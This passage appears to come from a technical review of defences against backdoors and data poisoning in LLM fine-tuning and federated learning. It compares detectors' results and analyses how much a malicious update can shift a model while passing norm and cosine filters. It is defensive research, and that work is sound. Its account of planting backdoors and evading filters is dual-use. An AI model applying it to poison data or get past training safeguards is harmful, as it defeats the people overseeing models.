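An older detector, GraCeFul, looks for that agreement. In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that a backdoor is simpler than the ordinary task because it maps many inputs to one output. They treat each example's last-layer gradient as an image and apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites it as a mixture of slow and fast waves. They keep the slowest sixty-fourth of the waves and compress these to 32 numbers per example. They then divide the examples into two clusters by cosine similarity and discard the smaller one.

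In their tests on Llama-2-7B, with three of the same triggers, GraCeFul found 87% to 89% of poisoned examples on WebQA and at least 98% on the other datasets. The attack success rate fell to zero in all 12 cases. They report that it works with other clustering algorithms and with a module in the last attention layer, but fails with a module in the first. They did not test it without the frequency transform, so the transform's contribution is unclear. Whoever built the vocabulary chose the order of its tokens, and a different order would change which waves in the transform are slow.

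GraCeFul always makes two clusters, even when no examples are poisoned. GradSentry, which comes from the same university and shares two co-authors with GraCeFul, compares the methods.

| Dataset | Poisoned examples found, GradSentry | Poisoned examples found, GraCeFul | Clean examples discarded from a dataset with no poison, GradSentry | Clean examples discarded from a dataset with no poison, GraCeFul |
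|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% | 89–90% | 10.6% | 47.5% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 100% | 0.1% | 4.3% |
| CoQA | 100% | 99–100% | 0.1% | 22.4% |
| NQ | 100% | 98–100% | 0.6% | 8.3% |

GraCeFul also did much worse in an outside test by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*. They used lower poisoning rates, from 1% to 5%, and included Chinese-to-English translation. On one translation dataset, GraCeFul found 98% of the poisoned examples whose trigger was an unusual sentence structure. It found only 49% of those with a rare-word trigger and 34% of those with a combination of words, and both of those backdoors still worked. On CoQA, it wrongly flagged 17% to 21% of clean examples. They attribute the failures to noise and to GraCeFul's assumption of a single trigger. Clean translations are also longer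 than question-answering responses, so an added sentence changes them proportionally less.

Chen and colleagues' method, RFTC, looks for poisoned examples by examining their responses, without using gradients or the trigger. A reference model with less than a tenth of the main model's parameters first answers each training prompt. RFTC flags an example as suspicious if any sentence in its training response shares very few two-word sequences with the reference model's answer. It then clusters the suspicious responses by the words they contain, giving less weight to common words. Responses that contain the same malicious sentence lie close together, so RFTC treats the most spread-out cluster as clean and discards the others.

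RFTC found 96% to 99.8% of poisoned examples in the main tests, with a false-positive rate that rounded to zero. The attack success rate fell to zero. RFTC needed about a sixth as much GPU computation per example as GraCeFul. On entirely clean data, it discarded 0.04% to 9.4% of examples. The method depends on a reference model that can produce a comparable answer, which the paper acknowledges is difficult for open-ended questions.

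It is hard to tell from these results how much gradients add to simpler checks. GradSentry and GraCeFul were very accurate on datasets in which a tenth of the responses ended with the same sentence, but a search for repeated phrases would also find that sentence. Gradients could be more useful if the malicious responses differed in wording but taught the model the same behaviour, or if no reliable reference answers existed. Neither method has been tested on such a backdoor.

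Of these detectors, only GradSentry has results against an attacker who adapts to it. Its developers added ordinary sentences to poisoned prompts and varied how much of the correct answer came before the malicious sentence. GradSentry still found every poisoned example in all eight tests. But the malicious sentence, the likely source of the high entropy, stayed the same. The developers limit their claim to this attack and leave direct attempts to lower the entropy for future work. The main experiments on GraCeFul and RFTC include no adaptive attacker.

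### Gradients when the model is in use

*Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) uses gradients to examine a text classifier that already contains a backdoor. Its method, X-GRAAD, computes how strongly the score of the predicted class depends on each input token. Because this gradient is taken with respect to the input, it shows which words matter to the finished model but does not directly measure how a training example changed it.

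For each token, X-GRAAD divides the norm of this gradient by the sentence average. It then multiplies the result by the attention the token receives above the average, where attention is the weight the network gives to a token when processing the others. The highest product in the sentence is the anomaly score. If the score exceeds a threshold based on clean sentences, X-GRAAD alters one or two characters in the most suspicious tokens and classifies the sentence again.

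Das and colleagues tested three small models (BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT) on three datasets with three attacks. The attack success rate was at most 9% in 26 of the 27 cases. In the remaining case, which used ALBERT, it was 20%, and clean accuracy was about ten percentage points lower than with the other defences. The ALBERT threshold was strict enough to flag about 35% of clean validation sentences, compared with 5% for the other two models.

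These results fit the shortcut explanation well, because a finished model that relies on one rare word should be unusually sensitive to it. We can't tell from them whether the training examples had unusual gradients. The method's signal would also be weaker if the trigger were a style or an ordinary topic spread over many words. The main experiments do not include an attacker who adapts to the score.

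### A fixed number of poisoned documents

All the filters above were tested on datasets with at least 1% poisoned examples, but the share can be far smaller in large datasets. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The backdoor, which made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

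Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. When they packed many poisoned examples into each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suggest that the model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, but leave this for further study.

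Each poisoned document keeps its effect as the clean data grow, which is encouraging for detection. If 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor among 260 billion tokens, their combined influence must be far out of proportion to their number. But each document's gradient could still be ordinary. Clean text rarely contains the trigger, so it may do little to undo even small changes that consistently link the trigger to gibberish.

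A tiny share of poisoned examples is hard to isolate. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest dataset has about 260 million of them. At a false-positive rate of 0.06%, its best result on clean data, GradSentry would flag 156,000 clean documents along with the 250 poisoned ones. A trainer could discard them all without losing much data, but couldn't conclude from the flags that anyone had attacked the dataset. The poisoned documents would also be far too few to form a visible second peak, so GradSentry would fall back on its fixed threshold, which doesn't suit every model. GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on short questions with a seven-billion-parameter model. At that speed, scoring every document would take 60 to 150 days on one processor.

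### Clean data that create a backdoor

A more basic problem is that an example's effect can depend on the rest of the dataset. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 responses that contained only numbers. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users. A copy fine-tuned on the combined data answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

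Longer training does not explain the result, because the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect. The type of clean data matters too, since replacing the clean number lists with general instructions made the German responses disappear. In a dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, the backdoor was strongest when 30% were poisoned and absent when all or none were.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so the model can't tell which one goes with the hidden tendency to speak German. It attributes the tendency mostly to the task, which is the stronger feature, and so doesn't show it in ordinary conversation. Clean number lists without Michael rule out the task and leave the name. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the tendency that the name triggers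 in conversation is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is to train the language model to attribute the tendency to the task and to the name, respectively. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L = 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises $L$ to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. This mathematical model doesn't explain every result. For instance, enough poisoned examples taught another language model, Gemma-3-4b-it, to speak German without any clean data.

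The effect also occurs without a hidden message from another model. Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch and the label "7". The classifier then labeled 9.8% of patched digits from other classes as 7. After they added 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4, this rose to 60.5%.

These results are compatible with those of Souly and colleagues. Their fine-tuning data always included equal numbers of poisoned examples and harmful requests that lacked the trigger and were refused, so it already contained the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add. Clarke and colleagues also found that a minimum number of poisoned examples was necessary, about 500 for Qwen3-8B with 100,000 clean examples.

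Because GradSentry scores each example at the starting model, it would give a poisoned number list exactly the same entropy whether or not the clean lists were in the dataset, although the backdoor forms only when they are. The score might still be unusual, but it can't show whether the example will do harm. Training on only a suspicious subset would also be misleading, because the model would seem unaffected. A method that measured influence by removing examples could attribute the backdoor to the clean lists, since removing them also removes the backdoor.

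The German lists would be a hard test for all the filters in this section. They contain no malicious sentence for RFTC to find, and they follow the same format as the clean lists, so response length should do little to distinguish them. Their gradients might differ from those of the clean lists later in training, as the model starts to connect the name with German. But even then the raw gradient may not be the right thing to measure. When Clarke and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4b-it with plain gradient descent instead of the optimiser AdamW, which rescales each coordinate of the gradient, the model never learned to answer Michael in German.

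## Client updates in federated learning

A client update adds up the gradients of many training steps, which can blur the differences between poisoned and clean examples. Suppose a malicious client poisons a share $r$ of its examples and takes $\tau$ steps with learning rate $\eta$. On average, its update is

$$\Delta = -\eta\sum_{s=1}^{\tau}\left[(1-r)\,c_s + r\,b_s\right]$$

where $c_s$ is the average clean gradient at step $s$ and $b_s$ is the average poisoned one. Averaging within each batch shrinks the poisoned part by the factor $r$, and adding up the steps dilutes any difference that lasts only a short time.

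The more consistently the clean gradients point in one direction, the less of the difference survives in the client's update. Suppose a client makes 300 steps with 10% of its data poisoned. The poisoned gradients are five times as long as the clean ones, perpendicular to them and all aligned, but disappear after 30 steps because the local model has learned the trigger. Measured in clean gradient lengths, they add up to 30 × 0.1 × 5 = 15. If the clean gradients of all 300 steps pointed the same way, they would add up to 300 × 0.9 = 270, and the poison would turn the update by only 3 degrees. If the clean gradients had an average cosine of 0.01 between steps, they would largely cancel and add up to about 31, and the same poison would turn the update by 26 degrees.

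Clean examples on the same client can also mask the effect of the false labels on its update. Training on a sandal image with the trigger and the label "coat" lowers the score for "sandal", while training on the client's ordinary sandals raises it. *FL-Defender* (2022) uses this argument to predict that backdoors show less in last-layer gradients than label flipping does. In label flipping, the attacker mislabels a whole class, so no correctly labelled examples of it remain to offset the change.

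### The bias in the last layer

Bilgin (2021), in *Anomaly Localization in Model Gradients Under Backdoor Attacks Against Federated Learning*, looked for the part of the update where a backdoor shows most clearly. In the last-layer formula, the gradient of an output bias is just the error, so a false label should affect it most directly. Ten clients trained on non-IID CIFAR-10 data. One labelled cars with a stripe as "bird", and copies of these pictures made up a third of its data. Bilgin recorded how far each client moved the final-layer biases in each round. The malicious client stood out at first, but looked like the others after about round seven. Bilgin saw no anomaly in any other weights.

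When the anomaly faded, the backdoor still rarely worked, so the fading was not caused by the shared model learning the trigger. Bilgin attributes it partly to the local and shared models converging, and partly to each batch averaging poisoned examples with clean ones, whose errors shrink as training goes on. The number of examples with each label may also matter. When a third of a client's examples are labelled "bird", raising the bias for "bird" quickly lowers the loss before the network has useful features. In a run where all of the malicious client's data were striped cars labelled "bird", the anomaly lasted through every round. An honest client with only bird photographs would push the same bias in the same way.

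The anomaly was also harder to see when several clients split the same poisoned data. With two clients, the anomaly faded by about round five, and the backdoor worked better. With five of the ten clients, it never stood out. At a learning rate ten times higher, a single malicious client's deviation rose and fell in most rounds. Bilgin suggests that honest clients kept weakening the backdoor, which raised its error and made the malicious client's next update larger.

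### Length, distance and similarity

Most defences compare whole updates. The simplest, norm bounding, is based on the assumption that backdoor updates have larger norms than honest ones. The server clips the norm of each update to a fixed limit, as DP-SGD clips the gradient of each example.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested whether limiting the norm of client updates stops a backdoor attack. They used digits handwritten by 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round. One client per round was malicious and tried to make the model read 7s by certain writers as 1s. It used model replacement: it trained a backdoored model locally and multiplied the update by roughly the number of clients in the round, so that the average would land close to the backdoored model. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had norms below 2. A limit of 3 stopped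 the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary digits. A limit of 5 stopped it only if the server also added a little Gaussian noise.

The limit was effective here largely because the attacker multiplied its update. To stay within a limit of 3 after multiplying by 30, the attacker had to keep its local change below 0.1, far less than many honest clients changed the model. An attacker present in many rounds may not need to multiply its updates.

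The method also worked less well on text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that a limit of 10 on Reddit comments left three backdoors with success rates of 60% to 70%. On Sentiment140, a collection of tweets labelled by mood, a limit of 15 left a success rate of 43%, and adding noise reduced it to 35%. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) found that clipping and noise strong enough to stop its backdoor also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task.

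Krum looks at distance instead of length. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no fixed weighted average of the updates can tolerate even one malicious participant, since that participant can send whatever vector moves the average to where it wants. Krum assumes that honest updates lie close together and malicious ones lie far away. In the slightly adapted version in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), with $n$ updates of which at most $f$ are malicious, the server picks the update

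$$k^* = \arg\min_j \sum_{i \in N_j}\|\Delta_j - \Delta_i\|^2$$

where $N_j$ contains the $n-f$ updates nearest to $\Delta_j$. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, which wastes less honest work. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) gives a version that tolerates any number of malicious clients below half.

Krum's guarantee weakens as honest clients' updates differ more. *Fixing by Mixing* proves that the squared distance between the update Krum selects and the honest average is at most $6(1 + f/(n-2f))$ times the honest updates' mean squared distance from that average. With $n = 20$ clients, $f = 4$ of them malicious, the factor is 8.

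FoolsGold starts from the opposite idea, that malicious clients resemble one another too closely because they all train toward the same target. As Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) describe in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, it takes each client's highest cosine similarity with any other client, using only the last layer:

$$v_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_j)$$

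FoolsGold gives a client with a high $v_i$ a small weight in the average. The weight is essentially $1 - v_i$, which FoolsGold then rescales to widen the differences between clients' weights.

FLAME combines direction, size and noise. It clusters updates by the angle between them, keeps the majority cluster $A$, clips each remaining update to the median norm $S$, and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to $S$:

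$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}\Delta_i\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{S}{\|\Delta_i\|}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

The clustering relies on the assumption that most clients are honest and send updates that point in similar directions. Clipping and noise are meant to weaken any malicious update that gets through.

*MARS* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested these methods against ordinary model replacement on mildly non-IID CIFAR-10 data, with four malicious clients among the 20 in each round.

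| Method | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Malicious clients caught | Honest clients wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 78.3% | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-Krum | 85.2% | 9.7% | 100% | 0% |
| FoolsGold | 85.1% | 9.7% | 100% | 12.5% |
| FLAME | 84.9% | 8.7% | 100% | 31.3% |

About 10% is the lowest attack success rate a filter can reach in this test, because the rate stays there even when the filter removes every malicious update and keeps every honest one. FLAME wrongly removes the updates of five of the 16 honest clients, which leaves 11 of the 20 updates, the smallest possible majority.

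All three methods did well here, although Krum and FoolsGold rest on contradictory assumptions. Krum relies on malicious updates being outliers, which holds when honest clients have similar data and the malicious ones are few, or exaggerate their updates. A large group of attackers who send nearly identical updates may form the tightest cluster, which would help them get past Krum. FoolsGold relies on malicious updates being unusually similar to each other, which holds when honest clients have varied data and at least two malicious clients share a goal. It therefore can't detect a lone attacker, and it may penalise honest clients if they all have similar data.

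Xu and colleagues found that how well FoolsGold works depends heavily on the type of attack. They tested it on IID CIFAR-10 data with 20 clients, four of them malicious. Neurotoxin, which confines all malicious updates to the parameters that honest clients change least, had an attack success rate of about 3%. They explain that this restriction makes the malicious updates more alike. The success rate was 51% to 61% for a distributed attack, in which each malicious client trains on a different piece of the trigger.

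### AlignIns

Xu and colleagues' own method, AlignIns, flags updates whose direction agrees either unusually little or unusually much with a reference. Its first measure, temporal direction alignment, is the cosine between a client's update and the parameters $\theta$ of the current shared model:

$$\omega_i = \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \theta}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\theta\|}$$

Malicious clients train for two tasks at once, so Xu and colleagues expect their cosine values to resemble one another and differ from those of honest clients. The cosine also stays informative late in training, when all updates become short.

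A cosine over millions of parameters can miss a change concentrated in a few of them. The second measure therefore compares signs. For each parameter, the server takes a vote on whether it should rise or fall, $p = \text{sgn}\left(\sum_i \text{sgn}(\Delta_i)\right)$. It then takes the $k$ parameters that a client changed most and computes the share whose signs agree with the vote:

$$\rho_i = 1 - \frac{\left\|(\text{sgn}(\Delta_i) - p)\odot \text{Top}_k(\Delta_i)\right\|_0}{k}$$

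$\text{Top}_k$ is a mask with a 1 for each of the $k$ largest changes and a 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the nonzero entries. By default, $k$ is 30% of all parameters.

Suppose five clients train a model with six parameters, and $k = 3$. Clients A, B and C are honest and have similar data, D is honest but has unusual data, and E is malicious.

| Client | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Agreement, three largest | Agreement, all six |
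|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 3/3 | 6/6 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 3/3 | 3/6 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 3/3 | 5/6 |
| D | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.7 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1/3 | 4/6 |
| Vote | + | + | − | + | − | + | | |

E's update has a norm of 1.33 and the honest ones range from 1.23 to 1.31, so a norm limit would hardly affect it. Counting all six signs would make E look more normal than B, because B's changes to the last three parameters are tiny and mostly noise. On its three largest changes, E agrees with the vote only on parameter 1, so it gets the lowest score.

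To decide which scores are unusual, AlignIns subtracts the median and divides by the standard deviation:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{x_i - \text{med}(X)}{\sigma}$$

AlignIns discards a client if $|\lambda_i|$ on either measure exceeds a radius, which is 1.0 by default. In the example, the median agreement is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.27, so E scores −2.5 and D scores −1.25. The default radius removes both, while a radius of 2 would remove only E. AlignIns then clips the remaining updates to their median norm and averages them.

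Xu and colleagues tested AlignIns on 20 clients, with both IID and non-IID data. For the non-IID data, they used a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to give each client a different mix of classes. The next table shows their CIFAR-10 results. The attack success rates are averages over three attacks, each tested with 30% and 50% of the malicious clients' data poisoned. These averages are recalculated from the individual results because the paper's printed averages for non-IID data do not match those results.

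| Method | Accuracy without attack, IID | Attack success, IID | Accuracy without attack, non-IID | Attack success, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 89.5% | 61.7% | 85.1% | 60.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 87.0% | 56.6% | 70.9% | 37.8% |
| FoolsGold | 89.5% | 42.6% | 86.0% | 35.8% |
| AlignIns | 88.6% | 2.2% | 83.8% | 1.9% |
| Perfect filter | 89.5% | 2.1% | 85.1% | 1.8% |

AlignIns performed almost as well as a perfect filter, which would remove every malicious update and nothing else. On CIFAR-100, it kept the average attack success rate below 1% with both kinds of data. It also worked when the server sampled 20 of 100 clients in each round, where FoolsGold failed completely.

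A further experiment tested how much of this success comes from direction. Against a BadNets-style attack on IID data, either measure alone nearly stopped the attack, with success rates of 3% for signs and 4% for the cosine. On non-IID data, the rates were 94% and 78%. Using both measures lowered the rate to 47%, and adding the final clipping step lowered it to 1.7%. This attack poisons data without scaling updates, so the large effect of clipping suggests that the malicious updates that passed the filter were longer than most honest ones. If so, this is better evidence of a difference in size than Sun and colleagues' experiment, in which the attacker deliberately scaled up its update.

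AlignIns is also sensitive to the radius. On the same non-IID data, widening it from 1.0 to 2.0 for both measures raised the attack success rate from 1.7% to 57%. A radius of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but lowered the model's accuracy on triggered pictures by five percentage points. If honest scores followed a bell curve and no attackers were present, a radius of one standard deviation would discard about a third of honest clients on each measure. AlignIns may therefore exclude many honest clients despite the small loss of accuracy in the table.

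### Looking at parts of an update

Mi, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection*, start from the observation that backdoored updates differ from honest ones in both magnitude and orientation. They argue that a single norm or cosine for the whole update gives an unclear boundary between the two groups. Their method, ARIBA, divides one convolutional layer into its kernels, the small grids of weights that respond to local patterns. It subtracts the average update of all clients and measures how unusual each kernel's change $M$ is, using the Mahalanobis distance:

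$$d = \sqrt{(M - \bar M)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(M - \bar M)}$$

$\bar M$ is the mean of all the kernel changes, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance. The distance gives more weight to changes in directions where kernels usually vary little. The theory of low-variance triggers suggests that a small backdoor change should be easiest to see in these directions. ARIBA flags the kernels with the largest distances and removes the clients with the most flagged kernels.

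In tests with 50 clients, five of them malicious, ARIBA removed all five for each of three types of backdoor. Attack success fell from 83% to 0% for a pixel pattern, from 90% to 13% for a fixed set of pictures, and from 67% to 23% for a semantic trigger. Mi and colleagues note that a clean model also gets some of these pictures wrong.

The server in these tests always removed ten clients, so it also discarded five of the 45 honest ones. In a round without an attack, it would discard ten of the 50 honest clients. Each malicious client multiplied its update by ten after the model had nearly converged, which probably made the anomalies easier to find. When the attackers used a much smaller multiplier, ARIBA missed some of them, but their backdoors also worked less often.

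Wang, Koyejo and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks*, avoid deciding which clients are malicious. For each parameter $j$, the server measures how strongly the $N$ clients agree on the sign:

$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{sgn}(\Delta_{i,j})\right|$$

If the result is below a threshold, the server leaves the parameter unchanged in that round. Otherwise it uses a trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values before averaging.

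In the five-client example, a plain average would change parameter 4 by −0.1 and parameter 5 by 0.1. Both changes go against the majority because E's values are much larger than everyone else's. Agreement on each of these parameters is 0.2, so a threshold of 0.5 would block both changes. Parameters 1, 2 and 3 have agreement of 0.6 or more and would still change. D would no longer influence parameter 2 but would still contribute to parameters 1 and 3.

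Wang and colleagues explain why honest updates can fail to counteract large malicious values. Networks that train well tend to have a flat loss, which means many parameters can change without much effect on clean examples. Honest gradients for those parameters are small, so a malicious client can determine their average with a modest change and copy honest behaviour everywhere else. The whole update may then look quite normal. Voting on the signs of the gradients keeps larger values from counting more, but noise can flip the sign of a very small honest gradient.

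Wang and colleagues tested the method on non-IID data against a backdoor that uses rare inputs, which honest clients seldom have. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 72% with plain averaging to 0.1%, and clean accuracy stayed at 68%. A trimmed mean alone left an attack success rate of 51%, while majority signs alone stopped the backdoor but reduced accuracy to 30%. On a Twitter sentiment task, the full method lowered attack success only from 44% to 30% and reduced accuracy by three points. They suspect that clients agree less in text tasks because sentiment depends on whole sentences.

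### Are raw statistics too coarse?

Wan and colleagues argue more generally that length, distance and similarity are only "loosely coupled" with backdoors, since none of them measures what an update makes the model do. Their main example is 3DFed, an attack designed to imitate honest updates. Its updates could be shorter than honest ones, and their cosine similarity was about −0.08 both with each other and with honest updates. The cosine similarity between pairs of honest updates ranged at least from −0.54 to 0.77, so the malicious clients were neither outliers nor unusually alike.

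The MARS defense estimates how strongly each neuron could react to a trigger. The server has neither the data nor the trigger, so it can't compare a neuron's output on clean and triggered inputs. MARS instead uses the neuron's Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much its output can change per unit change in its input, which the server can calculate from the weights alone. It takes the highest 5% of these values in each layer and divides the clients into two groups according to how the values are distributed. If the groups differ enough, it discards the one with the higher values.

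MARS caught every malicious client in nine combinations of three attacks and three image datasets. It wrongly flagged no honest clients in eight combinations and 3.6% in the ninth. These results are strong evidence that its measure is useful, but the measure is indirect. The full upper limit on a neuron's reaction also depends on the layers below and the size of the trigger. MARS drops these factors because they are the same for all neurons in one layer of one model, but it compares models from different clients, whose lower layers may differ.

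The criticism of raw statistics also applies mainly to attackers who imitate honest clients. Multi-Krum perfectly separated malicious clients from honest ones on all three of Wan and colleagues' datasets when the attackers used ordinary model replacement.

### Honest clients with unusual data

The main objection to these methods is that an honest client with unusual data also sends an unusual update. The client's data may be mostly one class, like that of the client with only bird photographs, or it may include the only examples of a rare class.

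The harm a filter does to accuracy is clearest when there is no attack, because every client it discards is then honest. In Xu and colleagues' tests without an attack, Multi-Krum lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points on IID CIFAR-10 data and by 14 points on non-IID CIFAR-10 data. On non-IID CIFAR-100 data, Multi-Krum lowered it by 18 points and AlignIns by 4. Average accuracy can also understate the harm. If only three clients have pictures of a class that makes up 1% of the test set, a filter that always discards those clients lowers accuracy by at most one point, but the model may never learn the class.

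Discarding honest clients can help the attacker. If a round has four malicious clients among 20 and the filter removes five honest ones, the malicious share rises from 20% to 27%. This may be why Multi-Krum raised the attack success rate in Wang and colleagues' non-IID tests, from 72% with no defence to 92% on CIFAR-10, and from 44% to 66% on Twitter.

The methods above partly account for differences between honest clients. AlignIns ignores small changes, whose signs vary most between honest clients, and the invariant aggregator blocks individual parameters while keeping every client. FoolsGold benefits from varied data because honest clients then look less alike. It lost no accuracy in Xu and colleagues' non-IID CIFAR-10 test. But these methods still treat disagreement or similarity as a sign of an attack, so they can't distinguish a rare honest pattern from a malicious one.

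Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, answer the objection by testing what an update does. They study decentralised learning, in which clients exchange models directly with their neighbours, without a server. In their method, ARGUS, each client uses its own data to search every model it receives for a small pattern that makes the model assign pictures to one class. This search alone produced many false alarms, because a neighbour with mostly cat pictures sends a model that tends to predict "cat" anyway. On CIFAR-10, clients that relied on it rejected 43.5% of all updates with IID data and 82% with strongly non-IID data. In the non-IID case, they were 13 points less accurate than clients that knew who the attackers were.

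In ARGUS, a client that receives a model asks the sender's other neighbours which trigger pattern they recovered from it. Neighbours should recover similar patterns from a backdoored model, because they are all reconstructing the same trigger. In a false alarm, each pattern depends on the neighbour's own data and looks random. With this check, the rejection rate on strongly non-IID data fell from 82% to 14%, about the same as for clients that knew which clients were attackers. Accuracy was 45.6%, compared with 48.4% for those clients, and the attack success rate was 6.9%. In the same test, Multi-Krum had an accuracy of 41.5% and an attack success rate of 17.8%.

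An ordinary federated server could not use ARGUS unchanged, because it has no data of its own to search with. Asking clients to examine one another's updates would weaken the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. The search covers only small patches added to a picture, not semantic triggers.

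## How much a backdoor can gain within limits on size and direction

A filter that accepts honest updates also accepts malicious ones within the same range of size and direction. We can use simple geometry to calculate how far such an update can push the model in a direction the honest clients didn't choose.

### The perpendicular part of an accepted update

Suppose the server accepts an update $\Delta$ only if its norm is at most $S$ and its cosine with the average honest update is at least $c$, where $c$ is positive. A real server can only estimate that average, because it doesn't know which clients are honest. The update splits into a part along the honest average and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part has the length

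$$\|\Delta_\perp\| = \|\Delta\|\sqrt{1-\cos^2\theta} \le S\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the update and the honest average. The server needs both limits. With only a cosine limit, an update could be as long as the attacker liked, and with only a norm limit, it could spend its whole length $S$ in any direction.

The next table gives the largest perpendicular part for three cosine limits. It also shows, as an example, how far one malicious client among 20 could move an equally weighted average.

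| Cosine limit, $c$ | Largest angle | Largest perpendicular part | Shift of the average in one round | Shift after 50 rounds without resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.87 $S$ | 0.043 $S$ | 2.2 $S$ |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.44 $S$ | 0.022 $S$ | 1.1 $S$ |
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.14 $S$ | 0.007 $S$ | 0.35 $S$ |

Even a cosine limit of $c = 0.99$ leaves 14% of the permitted length free. To halve the free part, the server has to cut the gap between $c$ and 1 to about a quarter of its size.

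The formula limits how far an update departs from the honest direction, which is not quite the same as limiting how much of a backdoor it can teach the model. A backdoor built from natural features may overlap with the ordinary task, in which case the part of the update parallel to the honest direction can also help teach the backdoor.

### Adding up over rounds

The last column of the table assumes that the malicious client takes part in every round and always pushes in the same direction, and that honest training does not counteract these pushes. At $c = 0.9$, the pushes add up to 1.1 $S$, more than the length of a whole accepted update. If the server drew 20 clients at random from 200, a single malicious client would take part in about five of the 50 rounds and reach only 0.11 $S$.

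Honest training resists only if the shift makes the model worse on clean data. Let $v$ be the direction of the shift, with length 1, and $s$ the distance the model has moved along it. The clean loss changes by approximately

$$L(\theta + sv) - L(\theta) \approx s\,(g \cdot v) + \tfrac{1}{2}hs^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $g$ is the clean gradient and $h$ is the curvature of the clean loss along $v$. If $v$ is perpendicular to $g$, the first term is zero. Honest clients then push back only through the curvature, with a force $hs$ that starts at zero and grows with the distance. In a linear model with squared loss, $h$ is the average squared size of the clean data along $v$, so it is close to zero in directions that clean data barely use.

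Zhang and colleagues measured angles below 90 degrees between real backdoor gradients and clean ones, so a small step on clean data also slightly lowers the backdoor's loss.

If curvature does push back, it removes roughly a fixed share $\lambda$ of the shift in each round. With a malicious contribution of $u$ per round, the total after $t$ rounds is

$$s_t = u\,\frac{1-(1-\lambda)^t}{\lambda}$$

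which levels off at $u/\lambda$. Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, use a version of this model for clients that exchange models directly with their neighbours. They borrow it from epidemiology, with malicious updates as the infection and honest training as the recovery. They describe the constant rate of decay as an approximation, since the real process in a deep network is more complicated.

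For the client with $c = 0.9$, the total shift levels off at 0.44 $S$ if honest training removes 5% of it per round. If honest training removes only 1%, the total reaches 0.86 $S$ after 50 rounds and would level off at 2.2 $S$. The decay rate also determines how long the backdoor lasts after the attacker leaves. The shift halves in about 14 rounds at 5% and in about 69 rounds at 1%.

Whether these distances are enough depends on the backdoor. Suppose a backdoor needs a shift of 0.5 $S$ to work. Without decay, the attacker reaches that shift in 23 rounds at $c = 0.9$ and in 71 rounds at $c = 0.99$. With 5% decay, the attacker never reaches it at either limit, but adding a second malicious client at $c = 0.9$ would double the contribution and bring the time down to 17 rounds. The filter can therefore let some of the backdoor through, as long as decay removes it fast enough.

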